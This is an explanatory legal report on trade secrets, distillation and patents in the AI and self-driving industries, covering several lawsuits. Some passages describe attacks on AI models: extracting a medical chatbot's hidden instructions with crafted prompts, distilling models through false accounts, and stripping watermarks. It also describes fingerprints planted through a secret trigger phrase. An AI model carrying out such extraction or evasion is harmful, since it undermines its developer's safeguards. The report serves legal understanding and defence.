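An early lawsuit could have clarified some of this. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued a Canadian company called Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used carefully written prompts to extract trade secrets. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, expected the claim to look very strong at first. OpenEvidence later filed a similar suit against another company, Doximity, and moved its claims against Pathway into that case. The defendants argued that the chatbot's hidden instructions could not be secret if anyone could get them by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret claims, so the court never ruled on them, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*.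 In a separate suit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity-Health of using over 600 tailored questions to build a close imitation of OpenEvidence's model, but did not make a trade secret claim.

### Did the competitor use improper means?

An owner who can identify a secret must also show that the competitor acquired it improperly. US law expressly allows an engineer to buy a lidar and take it apart, and a paying customer who asks a model questions and studies the answers seems to be doing much the same.

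The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), from the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums and let the public look up quotes online. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) recounts how the defendants' bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. The court held that the whole collection could be a trade secret even though no single quote was. Compulife had implicitly allowed people to look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". Using a robot might therefore count as improper means. The judges compared this to *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which another court found it improper to photograph an unfinished chemical plant from a plane, although flying over the plant was legal.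 In 2024, according to Legal Layer, the appeals court upheld a finding of liability for the copying.

Tishler thinks a court could easily extend *Compulife* to distillation, but the two situations differ in important ways. Each quote in *Compulife* was a piece of the secret database, so the defendants could rebuild the database by collecting enough of them. A distiller instead infers how the teacher model behaves from its answers, which are not pieces of its weights. That is very close to the definition of reverse engineering. Legal Layer, which relies on *Compulife*, concedes that this is a good argument and that nobody has tested it. Compulife's website was also meant for people, whereas AI companies sell access meant for automated programs, so a huge number of requests does not necessarily exceed what they allow.

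Deception is a better basis for the claim than volume. The federal definition of improper means includes misrepresentation, and opening accounts under false identities fits it well. Legal Layer argues that access gained by concealment is not honest reverse engineering, and compares it to electronic espionage. The comparison seems a stretch for someone who types questions into a chatbot, but an owner who can prove misrepresentation does not also need to prove espionage.

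### Does breaking the terms of service count?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. In Legal Layer's view, a customer who accepts such terms and knowingly breaks them loses the right to reverse engineer. The newsletter cites *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which a court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Hrdy notes that some courts have gone further and treated access that knowingly violates terms of use as improper by definition.

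Breach of contract alone still looks like a weak basis for a trade secret claim. The statute covers breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but a promise not to train a competing model does not require anyone to keep the answers secret. *Bowers* shows that an owner can sue for breach of contract, but it does not establish that every breach is misappropriation. Contract terms may matter more in the EU, where they can restrict reverse engineering.

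Sokhansanj concludes that a trade secret claim against the kind of distillation AI companies have described is very unlikely to succeed. Legal Layer says that using false accounts is probably enough for liability, but accepts that a court might treat copying by a customer who got access honestly as only a contract matter. Sokhansanj has the better argument about a model's ordinary answers. An owner must prove both that there was a secret and that the competitor took it improperly, so a distiller who lied to get access could still avoid liability under trade secret law if the answers were not secret. The claim would be considerably stronger if the distiller obtained hidden reasoning.

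The owner could instead sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If the distiller publishes the student model's weights, a startup that downloads them has no contract with the teacher model's owner. Trade secret law can hold later users liable if they knew or had reason to know of the misappropriation, though Tishler finds it unclear how this rule applies to weights that anyone can download. Suing a developer in China brings further difficulties.

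### Copyright, patents and computer fraud

Copyright is of little help because US law requires a human author, and a chatbot is not human. OpenAI also assigns its rights in the answers to the user, so it would struggle to sue that user for copying them. Copyright may protect the teacher's code, but a distiller never copies that code, and copyright does not cover how a program functions. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) cites *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which an appeals court allowed companies to copy console software while working out how to make compatible products.

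A patent on the teacher's training method also helps little unless the distiller uses the same method to train the student. Steptoe suggests patenting functions that outsiders can observe. The owner could then compare a rival's product with the claim. But a broad claim to what a model does might fail under *Recentive*, which rejected patents on generic machine learning.

Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the act as covering people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Breaking the terms of service is therefore generally not enough to violate the act. But a distiller who returns under a false identity after the company has cut off its access may violate it, and the company would not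 have to prove that the answers were secret. The Center for Data Innovation, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), is less optimistic that this act or trade secret law can deal with large state-backed campaigns.

### Publication and independent discovery

Companies often give up secrets voluntarily. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and rivals built on it. A developer that releases its model's weights can no longer treat them as secret, although it may still keep its training data and methods secret.

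Rivals can also make the same discovery independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but did not publish the full method. That November the Allen Institute for AI published a method that rewards a model when a program can verify its answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot each described reasoning models they had trained in a similar way. Their work may not have been entirely independent, since OpenAI had revealed the general approach and US agencies allege that DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of American models. But the methods are now public, so later developers can learn them without querying OpenAI's models.

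A company that independently makes the same discovery as a rival may still be sued, especially if it has hired the rival's engineers. Dated records of its experiments, including the failed ones, are good evidence that it did the work itself.

### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

AI has also made it easier to work out how ordinary software was written. A compiler translates a program's source code into machine code, losing most of the names and explanations that make it readable. Reverse engineers try to write source code that produces the same machine code. An AI agent can propose a version, compile it, compare the result with the original and revise until they match. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) cites this automatic check as a reason the task suits AI agents.

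*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reported in October that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. One of their websites, decomp.dev, announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

This could weaken trade secret protection for any software that companies ship to customers. As rebuilding code becomes easier, a court may decide that competitors can readily discover the methods in a shipped program, and that the methods therefore no longer qualify as secrets, even if nobody has taken that program apart. A carmaker therefore has more reason to worry about the sensor-fusion program in its cars than about the training code on its servers. If the cars also contain unencrypted model weights, a buyer could copy them without needing distillation.

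Copyright may prevent a rival from selling a copy of code it has rebuilt, so it is safer for one team to describe what the program does and another to write a new program from that description. Breaking encryption to reach the code can violate a separate US law. EU law allows people to decompile a program without permission mainly to make other software work with it, and restricts what they can do with the results.

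### What the gap between open and closed models measures

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores.

The secrets of closed models may still last longer than three months. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a rival can match a score with a different method or through distillation without learning how the original developer trained its model. Closed developers also use new methods internally before they release anything, so a secret may be much older than the first public model that relies on it. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.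 Amazon and Moonshot were trying to match the same closed models, so how long those models' secrets last cannot explain the difference between them.

Distillation may explain some of the difference, but how much is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek accounted for the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's figures, yet its models are among China's most powerful.

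The gap also depends on computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI has delayed its next flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses access to computing power abroad. Chip restrictions could therefore widen the gap even if rivals were learning secrets as quickly as before.

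### What watermarks and fingerprints can prove

An owner who suspects distillation needs evidence that the rival trained on answers from the owner's model. Output from the rival's model about its origin is not enough. DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes directed users to OpenAI's interface when they asked how it was made, but it could have learned this from ChatGPT text on the public web.

A watermark is better evidence. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one. Before the model writes each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", then slightly raises the probability of the green words. Readers do not notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 green words, with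 a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts.

A student can inherit this preference from its teacher. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that someone with access to the student's weights can detect the watermark with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer can remove the watermark while keeping much of what the student has learned, so the absence of a watermark does not prove that the developer didn't copy the teacher.

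Fingerprints are more useful when someone has copied the weights. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues trained models to give a particular response to a secret phrase, and the response survived further training. If a rival's model gives the same response, it probably descends from the owner's weights. A student model trained only on ordinary answers would not normally have learned it.

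Tishler expects distillers to argue that they used the teacher only to check their own model's answers. Elon Musk made a similar point in court in 2026, when he admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models but said it was standard practice to use other AIs for validation. A watermark could also rebut this defence. Checking answers does not change a model's weights, so a student that has inherited a watermark must have trained on watermarked text. But that text could have come from a public dataset that someone else collected. To show who collected the answers, and whether they used deception, the owner needs its own account records. The owner must also have switched on the watermark in advance, because it cannot add one to answers a rival has already saved.

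## What happens when engineers take secrets to a competitor?

When an engineer takes confidential files to a competitor, the former employer often has good evidence against the engineer but much less against the competitor. To hold the competitor liable, the employer must generally show that the competitor knowingly obtained or used the secrets, or that the engineer used them in the new job. Most of that evidence is on the competitor's computers. Of four prominent suits involving AI and self-driving companies, two ended in settlements, a judge dismissed one, and one is still in progress.

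### Non-compete agreements

Companies would need fewer trade secret suits if they could stop their engineers from joining competitors. A non-compete agreement does this for a limited time, and most US states enforce one if its terms are reasonable. California treats these agreements as void, with narrow exceptions such as for someone who sells a business. Since 2024 this has applied even to agreements that employees signed in other states. Waymo, Uber, Apple, OpenAI and Nvidia are all headquartered in California, so an engineer can leave one of them and immediately start work on a similar product at another.

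Employers have sometimes argued that a new job is so similar to the old one that nobody could do it without using the old employer's secrets. Some states accept this theory, known as inevitable disclosure, but California's courts have rejected it, as a federal judge noted in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). An injunction under the federal trade secret statute cannot stop anyone from taking a job, so a California company has to wait for evidence that someone has taken particular information or threatens to use it. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have little other legal protection.

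The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Germany and China allow non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays the worker during that time.

### What the former employer must prove

Suppose an engineer takes a lidar maker's procedure for aligning lasers to a competitor. To win a lawsuit, the lidar maker must show that it owned a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it and, under California law, that this caused damage. It must describe the procedure precisely enough to distinguish it from what others in the trade know. A claim to "lidar know-how" is too broad, because much of that is general skill that the engineer may use anywhere.

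The two sides often fight over when the owner has to identify its secrets. Owners prefer to see the competitor's documents first, while defendants fear that an owner who has seen them will write a list of secrets to match. California law requires the owner to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand documents about them. In *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the federal statute has no such rule. The trial judge had struck out most of the secrets claimed by Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, at an early stage. The appeals court reversed because whether a description is specific enough is a question of fact, usually decided at summary judgment or trial. The ruling helps owners who sue under federal law, but they still have to define their secrets eventually.

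The lidar maker must also show that it took reasonable steps to protect the procedure. If it let engineers keep confidential work in personal accounts, or forgot to close their company accounts when they left, the defendant will argue that those steps were not reasonable.

Finally, the owner must show that the competitor acquired or used the procedure while knowing, or having reason to know, where it came from. An employer can also be responsible for what its staff do in their jobs. But in an early order in xAI's suit against OpenAI, the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the rule that an employer is not automatically responsible for a theft that a future employee commits for its benefit. The owner must allege that the employer later used the secrets, or that the thief used them after starting work there.

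### Waymo v. Uber

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files from an internal server, including designs for lidar circuit boards. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought later in 2016 for a reported $680 million. Before the purchase, Uber hired investigators, who found that Levandowski still had Google files. Uber also promised to protect him against some claims Google might bring.

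In December 2016, a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo engineer on an email containing a drawing of an Uber lidar circuit board that looked very similar to Waymo's. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 for trade secret misappropriation and patent infringement.

Judge William Alsup ruled on Waymo's request for a preliminary injunction that May. He found that Uber had hired Levandowski when it knew or should have known he had the files, and that at least some of the information had made its way into Uber's lidar work. He ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar and to return the files. But Waymo had listed 121 trade secrets, and Alsup thought few of them appeared to qualify or had been traced into Uber's devices. Levandowski refused to testify, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Uber fired him that month.

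The patent claims did worse. Waymo eventually asserted four lidar patents. Two covered designs that send and receive light through a shared lens, but the lidar Uber was then developing used separate lenses. In July 2017 Waymo dropped three of the four, which it had asserted against a design Uber said it had abandoned. The fourth covered a circuit that stores electrical charge and releases it through a laser in short pulses. Eric Swildens, an engineer with no connection to either company, spent about $6,000 of his own money asking the patent office to re-examine it. In 2018 an examiner rejected 53 of the 56 claims under review, partly because of an earlier patent from the lidar maker Velodyne.

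By the time the trial began in February 2018, only eight alleged trade secrets were at issue. The companies settled on the fifth day, before the jury could decide whether any secrets had reached Uber. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation the companies used, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. Waymo had earlier demanded $1.8 billion, according to Reddie & Grose's *Secrets, Patents and Driverless Cars* (2018). Uber's chief executive expressed regret about how the company had acted but said he did not believe that it had received any secrets.

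Alsup had referred the matter to federal prosecutors in 2017, and in August 2019 they charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or attempting to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document that tracked the progress of Google's project. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay Waymo about $757,000 in restitution. He had not begun the sentence when President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The pardon did not affect a separate arbitration in which Google had won about $179 million from him over his departure. That loss had led him to file for bankruptcy. Prosecutors have since used the criminal statute from Levandowski's case against another former Google engineer, Linwei Ding.

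Reddie & Grose, a firm of patent attorneys, suggested that Waymo might have been wrong not to patent the stolen technology. A patent would have bound Uber regardless of what a departing engineer took with him, and competitors could probably have worked out the lidar's design once Waymo's cars were on sale. But Waymo did have lidar patents, and they helped little because Uber could change or abandon a design and a stranger could cheaply challenge a patent's validity. The trade secret claims covered information that the patents did not, and gave Waymo grounds to investigate how Uber had obtained it. However, Waymo could claim as secrets only what it had left out of its patents.

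### Valeo v. Nvidia

Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, sued Nvidia over software that helps drivers park. Both companies were working on a project for Mercedes-Benz. Valeo supplied ultrasonic sensors and Nvidia supplied much of the software. Mohammad Moniruzzaman, a Valeo engineer on the project, joined Nvidia in 2021 and continued to work on it there. According to BNN Bloomberg, Valeo alleged that he took tens of thousands of files and six gigabytes of source code before joining Nvidia. Fortune (2023) reported, citing the complaint, that in 2022 he shared his screen on a video call with former colleagues, who recognised some of the code as their own.

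German police searched his home that May and found Valeo documents and hardware pinned to the walls of his workspace. Nvidia suspended him immediately and later dismissed him. A German court convicted him in September 2023 of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing Valeo's secrets.

Even with a conviction, Valeo struggled to prove that Nvidia had done anything wrong. It had already sued Nvidia twice in Germany. In one case, the court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed any of its secrets. In the other, Valeo withdrew its allegations after a neutral expert submitted a report. Valeo sued again in California in November 2023. Nvidia did not dispute that Moniruzzaman had taken the files and had access to them at work, but it denied that he had put any secrets into its software and said it had removed all of his changes anyway.

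In August 2025 Judge Noël Wise allowed Valeo to take four of the disputed secrets to trial on circumstantial evidence. Nvidia's engineers could still see Moniruzzaman's code in older versions of the software. The engineer who oversaw its removal had learned about Valeo's code from Moniruzzaman, and Nvidia had not used a "clean room", in which people who have never seen the disputed material rewrite the code. Nvidia's parking software had also improved quickly, from "disaster" failures in March 2023 to performing much better that June. A jury might have found innocent explanations for all of this, but Wise thought it could also reasonably find for Valeo.

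Wise also took a broad view of what counts as use. A company can be liable for using a secret as a starting point or to learn which pitfalls to avoid, even if it copies no code. For a machine-learning company, receiving a list of failed training runs could therefore be as damaging as receiving a working program.

Wise rejected Valeo's claims over three other secrets. Those claims relied largely on Mohamed Elamir, a second engineer who moved to Nvidia. Elamir had emailed himself a Valeo document while still working there, but he testified that he never used any Valeo material at Nvidia. Valeo's expert inferred otherwise from Elamir's work at Nvidia and from emails that Valeo did not submit to the court. Wise considered part of this argument to be inevitable disclosure under another name.

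The companies postponed the trial to January 2026 so they could negotiate, then settled in December 2025 without disclosing the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

### xAI v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI had evidence against one of its engineers but could not connect that evidence to OpenAI, which had recruited him. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI alleges Li admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

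The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that several employees had taken source code and other secrets when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to gather evidence, on the grounds that it should have investigated before suing.

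The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, his slides described which of its training recipes had worked best and what problems it had found, and the first page was marked "confidential material". The audience included OpenAI specialists in the same training methods, and xAI argued that they must have realised they were hearing secrets.

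On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. Asking candidates about their past work is routine in hiring, and xAI had alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI asked Li for anything confidential. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers should have recognised a secret. It was unclear whether Li had displayed the slides or how detailed they were, and xAI had not filed a copy. The label did not mention xAI, so the engineers could have thought it referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. Lin contrasted this with a case in which the defendant allegedly received a report marked with another company's name and "Internal Only". Li had refused to answer questions in separate litigation, but his silence could not show what OpenAI knew.

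Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known, because she thought a company does not "acquire" a secret under the federal statute by passively receiving it. This part of her ruling looks more vulnerable on appeal. The Ninth Circuit once defined acquiring a secret under a similar Idaho law as coming into possession of it, though it did not consider whether passive receipt was enough. xAI could also argue that arranging an interview presentation is not passive. But to revive its case, xAI would still have to overturn Lin's conclusion about what OpenAI knew. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July.

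### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer devices, not AI models. The other defendants are io Products, a hardware startup that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple alleges that OpenAI's leaders told job candidates to bring prototypes to "show and tell" sessions, according to Claims Journal's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). Apple also alleges that Liu exploited an authentication flaw to download confidential files after leaving the company. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple says it has reason to believe at least 11 other former employees kept or used its information.

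OpenAI denies the allegations and says that Apple is trying to frighten employees out of leaving. It argues that Apple has identified only broad categories of information, not specific secrets. It also blames Apple's own security, saying that Apple encouraged staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work and that Apple employees kept asking Liu technical questions after he left. Apple replies that the material in Liu's personal account is unrelated to the files he allegedly took from its network.

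Apple's allegations against OpenAI differ from xAI's on the point that defeated xAI, although the legal questions are similar and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* describes them as almost identical. Asking a candidate to bring a competitor's prototype is much closer to soliciting secrets than asking for a talk about past work. Apple also accuses people who actually joined OpenAI, including a senior executive whose knowledge a court could more easily attribute to the company.

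Apple has made faster progress than xAI. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on an expedited schedule and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a company representative under oath. At a hearing the next day, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information, but called Apple's proposal to inspect all relevant devices a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026), without admitting that it had used the secrets.

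On 27 November OpenAI filed its own claims against Apple, alleging that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months took information about an unreleased device and OpenAI's plans for future hardware. In October it had told the court that he sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and presented its plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working with it. Apple denies using the employee to obtain OpenAI's information and calls the claims a distraction, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). OpenAI now has to connect a competitor to an employee's alleged theft, which xAI could not do. Proving that the presentation took place and revealed OpenAI's secrets would be a good start.

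The case is still open in early December 2026. News reports of the countersuit do not mention a ruling on Apple's request for an injunction or OpenAI's motion to dismiss. However, defendants usually file counterclaims with their formal answer, which is not due while a motion to dismiss is pending, so Davila may already have denied at least part of the motion.

### Proof, cost and delay

Proving use may be harder still when the secret is a training method, because nobody can read the method off a model's weights the way Valeo's engineers could recognise their source code on a screen. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would have faced this difficulty next if its complaint had survived. xAI would probably have needed OpenAI's experiment logs, code history and internal messages. A court will generally not order a competitor to produce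 such records until the secret's owner has made a plausible claim against it, which is hard to do without seeing them.

A trade secret owner has a better chance of winning if it investigates quickly. Download records, messages with recruiters and clearly labelled documents can help show what the competitor knew. A company that hires from competitors can protect itself by telling candidates not to bring or discuss confidential material. If it finds that an employee brought some, it should preserve the evidence and rewrite the affected code in a clean room. Nvidia acted quickly against Moniruzzaman, but its rewrite of the code still left enough doubt to warrant a trial.

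These suits are expensive even when they end early. xAI's case against OpenAI never got past the complaint, but OpenAI asked the court in July to make xAI pay about $1 million of its legal fees, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). The federal statute allows such awards against owners who sue in bad faith. Motorola won a verdict of hundreds of millions of dollars against Hytera, but none of the four cases here has produced a verdict on whether the competitor misappropriated anything.

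Waymo settled just under a year after suing, which is fast for a case of that size. Valeo's California case took about two years and ended more than four years after the engineer changed jobs. An AI company's training methods could be obsolete by then, so a quick court order to stop using them may be worth more than damages later. OpenAI gave Apple its promise about three months after Apple sued.

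## How do AI and self-driving companies use the patents they hold?

AI and self-driving companies use patents to sue competitors, to discourage competitors from suing them, to attract investors and to earn royalties. But several recent suits over driving technology come from patent owners that do not make cars. A carmaker cannot easily threaten these owners with its own patents, so it has to fight the suit or pay.

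### Who holds the patents

Ocean Tomo, a consultancy that values intellectual property, reports 135,828 self-driving patent filings for the United States and 132,844 for China. Six of the ten largest owners are American and four are Asian. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has about 3,500 active or pending patents, and Waymo has nearly as many.

Ocean Tomo does not explain how it counted. Its national totals could refer to where companies filed or to where they are based, and the two can differ. Toyota, for example, is Japanese but files many applications in the United States. The consultancy also defines self-driving patents broadly, since one of its three categories includes infotainment. Ocean Tomo reports that filings fell for the first time between 2022 and 2024 and sees this as a sign of a maturing industry. The actual fall may be smaller, because a count made in 2025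 would miss applications from 2024 that were not yet public.

The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 patent families for generative AI from 2014 to 2023. A patent family groups the applications that cover one invention in different countries. More than 38,000 of these families came from China and about 6,300 from the United States. The largest holders were Tencent, Ping An and Baidu.

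Most of the Chinese patents probably have no effect outside China. In 2019 the same organization reported that applicants had extended about a third of all AI applications to at least one other jurisdiction, but only about 4% of those first filed in China. These figures are old and do not separate out self-driving patents. Companies must pay for fees and translation to file abroad, so those that do presumably expect the patent to be worth something.

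Even a careful count of patents is a poor measure of their value, because it gives a patent on a lidar circuit the same weight as one on a dashboard menu, and an owner can divide one invention among several patents. Pending applications may never become patents. The value of a patent depends on whether competitors need the invention, whether the owner can prove that they use it, and whether the claims would survive a challenge. Waymo had a large portfolio when it sued Uber, but it asserted only four lidar patents and dropped three of them.

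### Honeywell Aerospace v. Rivian and Lucid

On 18 September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, sued two electric carmakers, Rivian in Arizona and Lucid in the Eastern District of Texas, a court that patent owners have long favoured. The seven patents asserted against Rivian cover safety monitoring, autonomous navigation, traffic displays, sensor fusion, laser-based navigation, hazard detection and software licence management, according to *Honeywell Aerospace Sues Rivian and Lucid Over Patents* (Castillo, 2026).

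Most of this technology came from aviation, so whether the patents cover cars will depend partly on how their claims are worded. A claim that specifies an aircraft does not cover a car, but a claim to any "vehicle" might. Rivian could then try to invalidate that broader claim using earlier work on cars as well as on planes.

Honeywell wants an injunction and damages, including extra damages for wilful infringement. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner who wants an injunction has had to show, among other things, that money would not be adequate compensation. That is difficult for a company that does not compete with the infringer, so Honeywell is more likely to get payments than an order that stops Rivian from selling cars. Honeywell Aerospace sued less than three months after it split from Honeywell International. Castillo, who runs a news site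 for Rivian owners, suspects that the new company looked at its patents and decided to seek payment for them. The suits were less than three months old in early December 2026, so the courts are unlikely to have considered their merits.

### Intellectual Ventures v. Tesla

Intellectual Ventures develops some inventions itself but is better known for buying other people's patents and licensing them. Its *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2024) says the company has acquired more than 70,000 patents. In April 2024 it asserted 12 patents against Tesla. RPX's *IV Files Against Tesla in Austin . . . and in Waco* (2024) reports that the suit targeted Autopilot, the cars' wireless services and Tesla's use of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Two of the patents had already appeared in suits against other carmakers, including GM, Honda and Toyota.

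By June 2025, 11 patents remained in Intellectual Ventures' suit against Tesla. Ex Parte's *Intellectual Ventures II LLC v. Tesla Inc*, a summary of the amended complaint, gives them priority dates between 1991 and 2012. An examiner uses the priority date to decide which technology came earlier. The 1991 patent covers a way of recognising targets in images. Another, from 2004, describes a camera system that helps a truck driver reach a loading platform, and its claims might cover Tesla's automatic parking. The owner of an expired US patent can still seek damages for infringement that took place while the patent was in force, up to six years before the suit.

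Intellectual Ventures alleges that Tesla wilfully infringed all 11 patents. It says it notified Tesla of two of them in August 2020 and of the other nine on 11 April 2024, the day before it sued. If Tesla first learned of those nine from that notice, it is very unlikely to have infringed them deliberately before then.

Tesla responded in court with counterclaims and asked the patent office to cancel many of the patent claims. It used inter partes review, in which the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reconsiders a granted patent in light of earlier patents and publications. The procedure is usually cheaper than a trial, and the challenger can win with weaker evidence than a court would require.

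The office's director can refuse a review without considering its merits. Intellectual Ventures asked the director to refuse six of Tesla's challenges, partly because the trial would come before the board's decision. In USPTO's *Decision Denying Patent Owner's Request for Discretionary Denial* (2025), the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, disagreed because she thought the board was better suited than a court to review so many patents on such different subjects. The board then agreed to review all 14 claims Tesla had challenged in a patent on multi-camera systems, according to Patexia's *Tesla, Inc. v. Intellectual Ventures II*.

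Tesla did less well against the target-recognition patent. It had told the court that a phrase in the main claim was too unclear to have a definite scope, but it told the board to give the claim its ordinary meaning. Tesla explained that the law does not allow challengers to raise lack of clarity in an inter partes review. In USPTO's *Order Granting Director Review, Vacating the Decision Granting Institution, and Denying Institution* (2025), Squires, who had since become director, found this explanation inadequate and cancelled the review. Tesla can still argue in court that the patent is invalid.

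The dispute seems to be unresolved. Law360's *Squires Orders Remand Of Partial Tesla Win On Camera IP* reported in October 2026 that Squires had thrown out part of a board decision in Tesla's favour and told the board to reconsider it. The decision probably concerned one of the two camera patents that Intellectual Ventures asserts. Alan Albright, the judge assigned to the court case in 2024, left the bench in August 2026, according to Law360's *Albright Left Key Issue In Billion-Dollar IP Fight Unanswered*.

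Tesla is also trying to limit the patent office's power to refuse reviews. Granite Vehicle Ventures has sued Tesla over programs that control a self-driving car's driving modes, and the office declined to review Granite's patent. Tesla (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether courts can overturn a refusal based on how soon a separate trial will take place. Law360's *Tesla Says Gov't Brief Shows USPTO Wants 'Absolute Power'* reports that Tesla was still urging the Court to take the case in October and told the justices that the office wanted "absolute power" over reviews. If refusals stand, patent owners will have a stronger position in settlement talks.

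### Deterrence, investment and royalties

Patents can deter suits between companies that make similar products. If one carmaker sues another over its braking software, the second can search its own portfolio for patents that the first infringes. Both may then prefer not to sue each other, or to sign a cross-licence. This gives a company a reason to own many patents even if it never intends to sue anyone, because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

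The threat of a countersuit doesn't work against a patent owner that sells no products. AI developers now face this problem too. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* that Flinn, a little-known Texas company, filed suits against both developers on 12 November 2026. Flinn asserts five patents on subjects that include attention mechanisms, reasoning and memory. All five were issued in 2025, but their applications date back to 2015 and 2016, before Google's researchers published the transformer. OpenAI's own patents will be of little use in its defence unless Flinn sells something that infringes them.

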